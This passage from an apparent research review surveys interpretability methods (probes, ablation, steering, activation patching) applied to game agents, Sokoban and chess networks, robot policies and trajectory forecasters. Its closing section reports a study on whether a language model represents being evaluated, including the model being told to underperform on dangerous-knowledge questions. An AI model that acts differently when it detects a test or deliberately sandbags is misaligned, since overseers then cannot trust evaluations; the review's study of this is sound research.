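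The test would examine whether an agent has kept a distinction that its present task doesn't require, which its ordinary actions don't reveal. The test isn't purely external, though, because researchers usually have to change the agent's weights. A poor score could also mean that the further training overwrote a useful representation or failed to use it.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

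The evidence so far concerns particular networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper defines a *world model* as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent receives a goal as well as the history so far, and its choices are not random. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*. The goal can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. For every goal up to depth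 $n$, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must manage 72%. From such an agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ whose error is at most:

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

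For a true probability of 0.8, a depth of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the estimate's error is at most about 0.06. The estimate improves as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a hesitant pedestrian steps onto the road 80% of the time when a car brakes, and that new pedestrians keep arriving, so the same state recurs. The agent receives a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can first sound its horn and then brake for ten such pedestrians, in which case at most $k$ of them must step out, or it can first flash its lights and then brake for ten, in which case more than $k$ must step out. The horn and lights don't affect later pedestrians and only show which alternative the agent has chosen.

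When $k$ is 7, the chance that more than seven pedestrians step out is 68%, so a perfect agent flashes its lights. When $k$ is 8, the chance that more than eight step out is only 38%, so it sounds the horn. The switch between 7 and 8 gives an estimate of about 0.8 for the probability that a pedestrian steps out. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, because choosing the worse alternative makes little difference when the two are nearly equal. Longer series of pedestrians reduce this error.

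Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method for recovering a model from an agent's policy worked better than the theorem guarantees. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's error bound useless, but the recovered model's average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

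*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes. It also covers agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and it needs only goals with two alternatives.

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about dynamics, but not where in the network that information is. The method builds its estimate from the agent's responses to many different goals. The proof doesn't require the hidden activity to contain the probability of 0.8 at any one moment, such as when a pedestrian hesitates in front of the car. An impractically large table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues therefore claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it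 to plan.

The method also takes the states as given, so it doesn't address Salfinger's question of how an agent gets from pixels to situations, or which differences between inputs the agent ignores. It also doesn't apply to most of the agents in the earlier experiments. DQN pursues a single goal, the score, so nobody can offer it the series of bets that the method requires.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows that such knowledge can be hard to locate even in agents with a component built to hold it. The study tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn to predict their own future hidden activity, on three simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers fed each agent's predictor a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with the activity that the real observations produced. Agents trained on pixels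 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate within a few steps. The agents may have taken task-specific shortcuts. The paper also raises the possibility that the policy and value networks contain the missing knowledge. Rewards alone can't show which explanation is right, and neither can the theorem, since each agent had only one task.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers can ask people what they know. Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness Salfinger adopted, developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to do this. A pilot or other operator works in a simulator, which freezes at an unannounced moment and blanks its displays. The operator then answers questions at all three levels, such as where the other aircraft are, which of them is a threat, and what it will do next. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's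 record. Two pilots who have flown identically up to the freeze can give very different answers. However, SAGAT interrupts the task, and it tests what people can remember and report, so it may miss knowledge they use but cannot put into words.

Half of this procedure transfers easily to an artificial agent. A simulator can stop at any moment and records the ground-truth state. Researchers can also write questions that distinguish situations with the same best action, such as whether a pedestrian is approaching or already crossing.

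Most game-playing and driving agents are hard to question because they have no output for answers. A probe trained on an agent's internal activations can supply them. Jaderberg and colleagues decoded 200 features from their Capture the Flag agent this way, and the features cover the past, present and future, so they come close to a SAGAT questionnaire. But pilots answer a SAGAT questionnaire themselves, while a probe is separate from the agent and may rely on information that the agent never uses. If the agent were trained to answer instead, it might learn the distinctions being tested from the questions.

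Blanking the displays also needs an equivalent. It stops a pilot from reading the answer off the screen, but a network like DQN has no memory beyond its last few frames, so blanking those frames would leave nothing to test. For such a network, researchers would have to record the hidden activity before the freeze and compare a probe on it with the same probe on the input. They could blank the input to a recurrent network, but they would need to check that it can handle blank images, since it may never have seen any in training.

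In a simulator, researchers can also continue from exactly the same moment many times, which is impossible with a pilot. They could copy the crosswalk scene and change what happens next, so that the pedestrian turns back in one copy and starts to run in another. If the agent can follow several goals, they could also change its goal, for example by asking it to warn only pedestrians who have not yet stepped out. If the agent then sounded the horn for approaching pedestrians but not for crossing ones, in scenes and combinations it had never trained on, its actions would show that it distinguishes the two. If it failed, it might still represent the difference but be unable to apply it to the new goal.

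## Changing the representation and watching the action

Probes and similarity tests can show that hidden activity correlates with a situation, but not that the agent uses that activity to choose its actions. Suppose one unit in a driving network is active exactly when a pedestrian is approaching, but the later layers give that unit a weight of zero. A probe could detect approaching pedestrians perfectly from the unit, and its activity would be the same in day and night scenes, but removing it would not change how the car drives. Behavioural tests show that the car brakes, but not which activity made it brake.

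An *intervention* tests whether a representation affects the agent's action. Researchers change part of the network's hidden activity while keeping the input the same, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the action changes as they predicted.

### Ablation, steering and replacement

In the cross-condition probe example, the network with a brightness unit has daytime activity of (1, 5) for an approaching pedestrian and (0, 5) for one moving away. At night, the second number is 0. Suppose the car brakes whenever the first number is above 0.5.

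*Ablation* removes activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If researchers set the first unit to zero, the car drives on towards an approaching pedestrian, but setting the second to zero changes nothing. This shows that the car needs the first unit to brake, but not what the unit stands for, because removing a unit that only passes on a command to brake would have the same effect. An ablation that has no effect can also mislead, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

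*Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers $w$ to the activity $h$, with a constant $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$h' = h+\alpha w$$

The list often comes from the weights of a probe, which point in the direction associated with a label. With $w=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=1$, the activity for a pedestrian leaving by day becomes (1, 5), and the car should brake even though the pedestrian is no longer in its way. This prediction is more specific than an ablation allows, because it requires one particular action.

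*Replacement*, also known as activation patching or resampling, copies activity from one run of the network into another. If $S$ is the set of units to replace, $x$ the input of the run that receives the activity and $x'$ the input of the run that supplies it, then:

$$h'_i=\begin{cases}h_i(x') & \text{if } i\in S\\ h_i(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The inserted numbers are ones the network really produces, although they may never have occurred together with the numbers around them.

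### Inserting a situation into another scene

Replacing a network's activity with activity recorded in another run can directly test whether two appearances of a situation share a representation. Researchers record the activity when a pedestrian is approaching at night, insert it into a daytime run where a pedestrian is leaving, and see whether the car brakes.

They have to replace only the units that seem to represent the situation, and choose those units from day scenes alone. If they replaced a whole layer in a network like DQN, everything after it would run exactly as it did in the night scene, so the car would brake no matter how the network represented pedestrians. The table shows what happens if they replace only the chosen units in the network above and in the earlier one with separate day and night units, supposing that the earlier one brakes if either unit is active. In both networks,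 only the first unit differs between the day scenes, so they replace that one.

| Scene that receives the activity | Scene that supplies it | Network with a brightness unit | Network with separate day and night units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving by day | Approaching by night | (1, 5), brakes | (0, 0), drives on |
| Approaching by day | Leaving by night | (0, 5), drives on | (0, 0), drives on |
| Approaching by day | Approaching by night | (1, 5), brakes | (0, 0), drives on |

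Only the network with a brightness unit always takes the action that suits the inserted situation. The last row is a *same-situation swap*, which should not change the action, but it does in the network with separate units because the number that represented "approaching" by day is 0 at night.

Even a successful swap may have transferred only a command to brake, with no information about the pedestrian. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter needs scenes in which the correct action also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the car can steer around a crossing pedestrian, and the free lane is on the left in the night scene and on the right in the day scene. If the activity copied from the night run represents a pedestrian in the way, the car should steer right in the day scene, even though it steered left at night. If it steers left into the occupied lane, the swap has transferred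 the earlier decision.

Steering needs a further control, because pushing activity hard in any direction may disrupt the network enough to change its action. Researchers can instead add random vectors of the same length as $w$ to the activity. If these make the car brake equally often, the effect is not specific to the probe's direction.

Interventions can also create activity that the network never produces by itself. With $\alpha=10$, the steered activity in the example would be (10, 5), and training never determined how the later layers should respond to it. Even activity copied from a real run can form an impossible combination, such as a pedestrian's position from a wide street inserted into a narrow one, where the same position is inside a wall. This makes a failed intervention ambiguous, because the network may use the representation but break down when someone edits it. It helps to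 try several strengths and to check that the agent still behaves competently in other respects.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this test. It examines a network that Langosco and colleagues trained for the same study as their CoinRun agents. The network takes a colour image of a maze as input and receives a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

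A *channel* is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it slides across an image, so each number corresponds to a place in the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze, and recorded the network's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place swap corresponds to a swap between day and night, because the walls differ but the cheese's location doesn't.

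In some examples, the network moved to the location of the cheese in the other maze. It had to follow the walls of the maze it was in, so the channels must have encoded a location rather than a series of moves. The example with the free lanes was meant to test for this.

The separation was less clean on another measure, the average change in the probabilities of the network's actions across every open square of 30 mazes:

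| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese channels disturbed the network more than swapping random ones, even when the cheese had not moved, so these channels probably carry information besides the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence the action in general. They also point out that the measure doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few at decisive squares.

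The researchers could also steer the network to a limited extent. When they set a single number in one channel to 5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, the network often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target. Averaged over all open squares in 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 after edits to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. It was harder to steer the network to targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

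The researchers also subtracted the network's activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity usually made it behave as if the cheese were hidden. The difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the difference did not make the network seek the cheese more.

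These experiments show that the network represents where the cheese is in the current scene and acts on it, but representing an object's location belongs to perception. They don't show that the network represents how the cheese is related to the walls, for example that it is close by but at the end of a long detour. The network's choices depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. An agent optimized only to reach the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance.

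In CoinRun, behaviour alone could not show whether an agent that ran past the coin had learned to pick it out. The study also helps with this question, because the maze network located the cheese outside the top-right block and still headed for the corner in some mazes.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether an agent that plays the game well represents the moves it will make later.

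The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with three layers. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the 8 by 8 grid. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no component built to predict the results of its actions. It receives the board as symbols, not as a picture.

The researchers trained probes to answer two questions about every square:

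- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and what the agent did in the rest of the episode determines the correct one. A probe that read only the agent's 32 numbers for a square did far better than one that read the board at that square. Adding the agent's activity at the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the first probe's results, so the agent seems to store each answer at the square it concerns.

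Together, the probes' answers look like a plan, with arrows that usually lead from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 more ticks, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately. The probes alone could not show that the agent followed the arrows, so the researchers edited them.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to every square on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. They tested this on 200 levels where the agent walks the route and 200 where it pushes a box along it. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

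| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions succeeded surprisingly often, possibly because disturbing every square on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long route. For the agent's own route, their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets of random directions, so testing only one set could have been misleading. The directions from the probes still did much better on average.

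Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones. Bush and colleagues attribute this drop to very strong edits pushing activity outside the network's normal range. Editing more squares on the long route raised the success rate when the edits were weak but lowered it when they were strong.

A different set of 200 levels gives better evidence that the agent uses its plan. Each has a corridor with a target at its entrance, a box next to that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. The agent does this and fails all 200 levels, although it solves most of them if it has to stand still for a few moves first. Adding the direction for "the agent will step onto this square" at the corridor entrance in layer 2 often led the agent to solve the level. Random damage would rarely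 make an agent solve a level it otherwise fails. The edit also changed what the agent did with the box before entering the corridor, even though the added direction was about the later step into it.

The editing experiments are therefore evidence that the agent represents the future and not just its next action. In Endsley's terms this is projection, but of a limited kind, because the agent will bring about that future itself. The experiments provide less evidence about how it represents the present position. When a wall appeared in the middle of an episode and blocked a planned route, the decoded plan changed in the examples the researchers show. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan stayed the same in two of their five examples. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some plans as finished and stop searching.

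### How the plan is stored and extended

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, examined another trained network with the same architecture and found that much of the plan is visible without a probe. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold parts of the plan. For example, a channel for pushing boxes right is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels mainly cover about the next ten moves, while others cover later moves. The network needs both when two boxes will pass over the same square in different directions.

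To test these labels, the researchers erased only what a channel had carried over from the previous step, then let the network compute the channel again from the current screen. This form of ablation removes a stored plan but keeps the activity close to its values in training. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference.

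They also edited activity at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different next action:

| Activity edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, repeated across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for the agent's movements | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for box movements | 82.5% |
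| Probe directions for the agent's movements | 20.7% |

The channels with the highest success rates contain only the next action, so a high success rate in this kind of test is a poor measure of how much a network represents about a situation. Changing a representation of something 20 moves away should often leave the next action unchanged. The channels for the agent's movements scored lower partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moments when it was pushing one.

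Editing with the probes worked less well than editing the channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of the edit changes those channels instead. The 20.7% rate doesn't contradict the rates above 90% in the experiments with long and short routes, because those experiments used different networks, probes and criteria for success.

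The study goes beyond most work on representations because it also traces how the network builds its plan:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels at the squares beside them.
2. Other filters extend this activity one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker filters take it around corners, into the channel for another direction.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a path. It also spreads back along a path that has run into a wall and erases it, so that another route can take over.
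4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested several of these steps by intervention. In one level, they made the negative activity near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a path was fading next to a square with negative activity. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels but only 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative activity also has other uses.

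Another edit tested what makes the network prefer one route. The network started with two partly drawn paths to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter needed two. The network normally takes short routes because they tend to connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

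The filters contain part of the game's rules, for example that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish where a network stores such knowledge. This network stores it in the weights, and the hidden activity holds the results of applying it to a particular board. Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and filters. The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning and the researchers can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

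### Looking ahead in chess

A chess network has to account for its opponent's moves as well as its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero on its own, without the program's search. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and each layer holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

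The test used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, chosen from 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move now.

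For each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the changed position and copied its activity, one square and one layer at a time, into a run on the original. In the early layers, the changed square mattered most. The target square of the third move became important in the middle layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the last layers.

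At layer 10, replacing the activity for the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among all squares other than the changed one and the targets of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55.

They then investigated how this information reaches the first move. *Attention heads* are components that copy information between squares, and the strength of each connection is a single number. One head in layer 12 often had a strong connection from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions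 where Leela found a single best line.

Leela could represent h4 as important because of the current position, without representing the rook's future move. A square where checkmate is possible two moves later is also important now, for example because the rook already has a clear path to it. The connection in layer 12 and the comparison with a weaker network make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The replacement also only removed information, which made the correct move less probable. The maze experiment inserted a different cheese location, but the researchers did not insert a different continuation here and check whether Leela chose the first move that suited it.

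On balance, the results suggest that the agent represents a future move and that this representation affects its present choice, at least in some positions. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about other positions, and they favoured puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original set was 47%. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

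*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work with a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had adapted to receive only the current position. The standard version also receives earlier positions, which makes altered boards harder to construct.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the replacements and ablations on what it calls forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in these cases. It argues that look-ahead works normally but that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, override it. If so, an agent can represent the right continuation and still play the wrong move. A behavioural test would record only the mistake, and improving the network's look-ahead would not address the cause.

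### Beyond small boards

All these networks were easier to edit because they keep a map of the board. The maze and Sokoban agents have filters that preserve the layout of the grid, and Leela has a list of numbers for each square, so a researcher who wants to change what it represents about h4 can start with the list for h4. DQN's last hidden layer has no such map, because each of its units can combine information from the whole screen. Researchers would first have to find a direction that represents the situation, and they might choose one that only correlates with it.

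A Sokoban box always looks the same, so the experiments also can't show whether an agent represents a blocked corridor the same way under different lighting. The maze study varied the walls around the cheese but not the cheese's appearance. These results therefore don't establish that an edit found when a network is shown a pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk would also work for one in a red coat at noon.

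Sokoban is also deterministic and fully visible. The future depends only on the board and the agent's own moves, so a single set of arrows can describe it. If a pedestrian might step out from behind a van, a network would need to represent several possible futures with different probabilities, and the Sokoban channels offer no evidence about how it would do that. The game also suits the method the agent learned, because boxes and targets are obvious places to start searching forwards and backwards. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without recurrent layers and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

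Results from continuous control are a reason for caution. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of a cart with a pole on it, then added noise to the planner's predictions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly while the predictions and the reward got worse, so a network can represent the present accurately and still predict the future badly. In the trained agents they studied, probes generally recovered speeds less accurately than positions, especially when the agents learned from images. To predict whether a pedestrian will reach the crosswalk before the car does, a network has to represent both their speeds. The Sokoban and chess networks never had to learn to represent speed, because nothing on their boards moves between turns.

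## Robots, driving systems and language-model agents

Games and robot simulators record the ground-truth state. No such record exists for a real kitchen or street, so researchers who study robots or cars there have to get labels from annotators, extra measurements or rules they write themselves. There is also no agreed list of situations to label in kitchens or on web pages, comparable to the named patterns in Hex, such as bridges and ladders.

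These systems are also trained differently from DQN, which learned from reward alone. The robot policies below learned by imitating demonstrations. Developers of chat models first train them to predict text, then tune them with written examples and usually some reinforcement learning. A network that learns by imitation only has to distinguish situations in which the demonstrators acted differently, and it can pick up coincidental patterns in their behavior. Most of these systems also start from networks pre-trained on internet data, so a representation may have formed before any training to act.

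### Relations and contact in robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, studied OpenVLA, a VLA trained on nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. They used a version trained further on ten simulated tasks. In each task, an arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate.

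Lu and colleagues wrote functions that computed labels from the simulation. Some labels were relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate or to the left of something. Others were action states, meaning whether the robot had grasped an object and which object it should move towards. Linear probes predicted both kinds with over 90% accuracy at most of the network's 33 layers. The researchers did not find the pattern they had expected, in which relations would appear in earlier layers and action states in later ones.

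These accuracies are hard to interpret. The researchers dropped labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but they didn't balance the rest, so a probe could still score well on a rare relation by always outputting "no". All the objects except the two bowls were also in the same places in all ten tasks, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge made probing much easier. They held out whole episodes, but those episodes took place in nearly the same scenes, so the experiment didn't test transfer to new scenes. They also used only successful episodes, in which the arm moves towards the plate exactly when it should. A probe for "should move towards the plate" may therefore have detected only where the arm was going.

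*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests whether probes detect the intended property or something that coincides with it. It mainly studies MolmoBot, a VLA that learned from simulated demonstrations. A probe for whether the gripper was touching the target object was 91.3% accurate on ordinary episodes. Contact comes at a predictable point in such episodes, so the probe could have relied on how far the task had progressed. The researchers therefore teleported the object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp, and the same probe still did well above chance.

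The network's representation of the task's phase was less robust. A probe could distinguish reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, but freezing the arm while it was reaching shifted the decoded phase towards grasping. It also raised the share of steps in which the network commanded a closed gripper by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm while it was placing an object lowered that share by 68 points. The researchers suggest that the arm stops in the demonstrations whenever the gripper opens or closes, so the network treats a motionless arm as a cue to open or close the gripper. The demonstrations gave the network little basis for distinguishing an arm that has reached the object from one that has merely paused.

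There is some evidence of transfer across scenes, though mostly for perception. Probes for the positions of the gripper and the target object worked in simulated houses that the researchers had left out of the fitting, with an $r^2$ of 0.92 and 0.75 respectively. The network encoded the distance between the two, a simple relation, in two nearly unrelated directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. A researcher who found only the direction for longer distances could edit it and wrongly conclude that the network does not use distance when it grasps.

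### Editing what a robot represents

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) edited activity in two VLAs that imitate demonstrations: OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on a real arm. In some layers, each unit adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, multiplied by how active the unit is. Because these networks started out as language models, they could calculate which words each list made more likely. They grouped units by words such as "fast", "slow" and "low", and held each group's activity at a constant value.

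In simulation, the "fast" units produced gripper movements 27.7% larger on average than the "slow" units. For the real arm, the researchers first trained π0-FAST on small sets of demonstrations that varied in speed or height, without labelling which was which. The "slow" units then produced the slowest movements, and the "low" units produced the lowest. The "fast" units, the "high" units and units chosen at random made little difference.

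Speed and height describe how the robot moves, not what is going on around it, so these edits aren't evidence about how the model represents situations. Häon and colleagues also report that a unit associated with "up" in one context may behave differently in another task or model.

Another reason edits are harder to interpret in robots is that a representation influences the robot's action, which changes the physical state and therefore the next representation (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*). Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, the speed limit, and researchers edit its network to represent the speed as 60. The car should slow down, whereas it would speed up if they had instead edited a command to drive at 60.

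In the MolmoBot experiments, researchers found this reversal when they edited the activity that encodes the angle of the robot's wrist. The wrist turned the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. If they kept the edit in place, the wrist ended up 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle in the opposite direction. When they edited the activity that encodes the gripper command, which they found by working backwards from the network's output, the command changed directly. The direction of the response can therefore help distinguish a representation of the present state from a command, at least for things the policy tries to correct, which could include a car's own speed but not a pedestrian's position.

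Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, came closest to inserting one situation into another scene. They recorded the hidden activity of a vision-language-action (VLA) model during one task and copied it into the network during another task in another scene. The robot should look for an object's counterpart in the new scene if the activity represented that object, but reach for positions from the original scene if it represented positions.

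Excluding near-ties, π0.5's actions were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, two other VLAs. On a real arm, π0.5 carried out the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random edits of the same size succeeded in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or the wrong block.

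Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", and that this explains why moving an object a few centimetres often makes them fail, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In π0.5, they replaced all the activity for the upcoming movements with copied activity in layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer component that generates actions. Activity that close to the output may already specify a finished movement. An earlier layer could have represented the object, and later layers could have worked out where to reach. Without the copied activity, the real arm went to the displaced object, so the policy must have used the current scene.

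A more selective edit gave better evidence of a shared representation. When the robot received no instruction, editing at the positions of the instruction's words restored the right goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. But a network can represent an instruction without following all of it. Probes identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, yet π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 trials when instructed *not* to.

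### Forecasting other road users

*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studies three networks that forecast where road users will go. The networks learned to match recorded traffic and don't drive a car. Their input is a list of past positions, speeds and headings, plus a map and the state of the traffic lights.

Researchers labelled each recorded movement by type of road user and, using thresholds they set, by speed, acceleration and direction. On one dataset, a probe of a network called RedMotion identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy. This is unsurprising because the input already contains the speed. None of the labels describes a relation, such as one driver giving way to another, or an intention that has not yet affected how someone moves.

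Taş and Wagner edited speed by taking the difference between the network's activity for fast and slow road users and adding it to the activity for other examples. The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the strength of the edit. In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route so that it still fitted the lanes, which suggests that the network combined the edited speed with the map.

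But the edit may not be specific to speed. The speed direction was only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration direction and 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Making a pedestrian "faster" is therefore nearly the same edit as turning the pedestrian into a vehicle. The reversal test used on the robot wrist also can't show whether the edit changed the forecasting network's representation of past movement or its forecast, because either change should raise the predicted speed.

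Taş and Wagner did not test whether the same traffic situation produces similar activity when it looks different. These networks receive no images, so such a test couldn't vary coats or daylight. It could compare the same interaction, such as a car giving way to a cyclist, at two junctions with different layouts. Their closest experiment changed the driving style. They altered the test data so that road users moved at about half their recorded speed, and an edit to the speed direction then reduced the average forecast error by 64%.

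In end-to-end driving, Guo and colleagues used SparseDrive to test which objects the plan depended on, not whether two versions of a scene share a representation. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) examines intentions, but appears to calculate them from descriptions of the car's speed, steering and lane position, not from hidden activity. In one scene, the car starts to move left before the calculated intention to change lanes becomes strong.

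### Prompts that look like tests

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts by writing text, such as commands to a web browser. Much of the work on these models concerns their own circumstances, particularly whether they represent that they are being evaluated. Being evaluated is a different kind of situation from encountering a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but in both cases researchers can ask whether different inputs share a representation.

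Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a representation of the difference between testing and ordinary use in the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the model's hidden activity for text associated with each, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of a linear probe. On a separate set of prompts, the probe they chose had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe also worked on several other datasets, so the model's activity does have something in common across differently worded prompts.

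The prompts that the probe classified as tests may share a style. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that these prompts often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe could also classify real users' maths questions as tests. The probe's direction also had little effect on behaviour. When the researchers told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence added to the prompt to suggest that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

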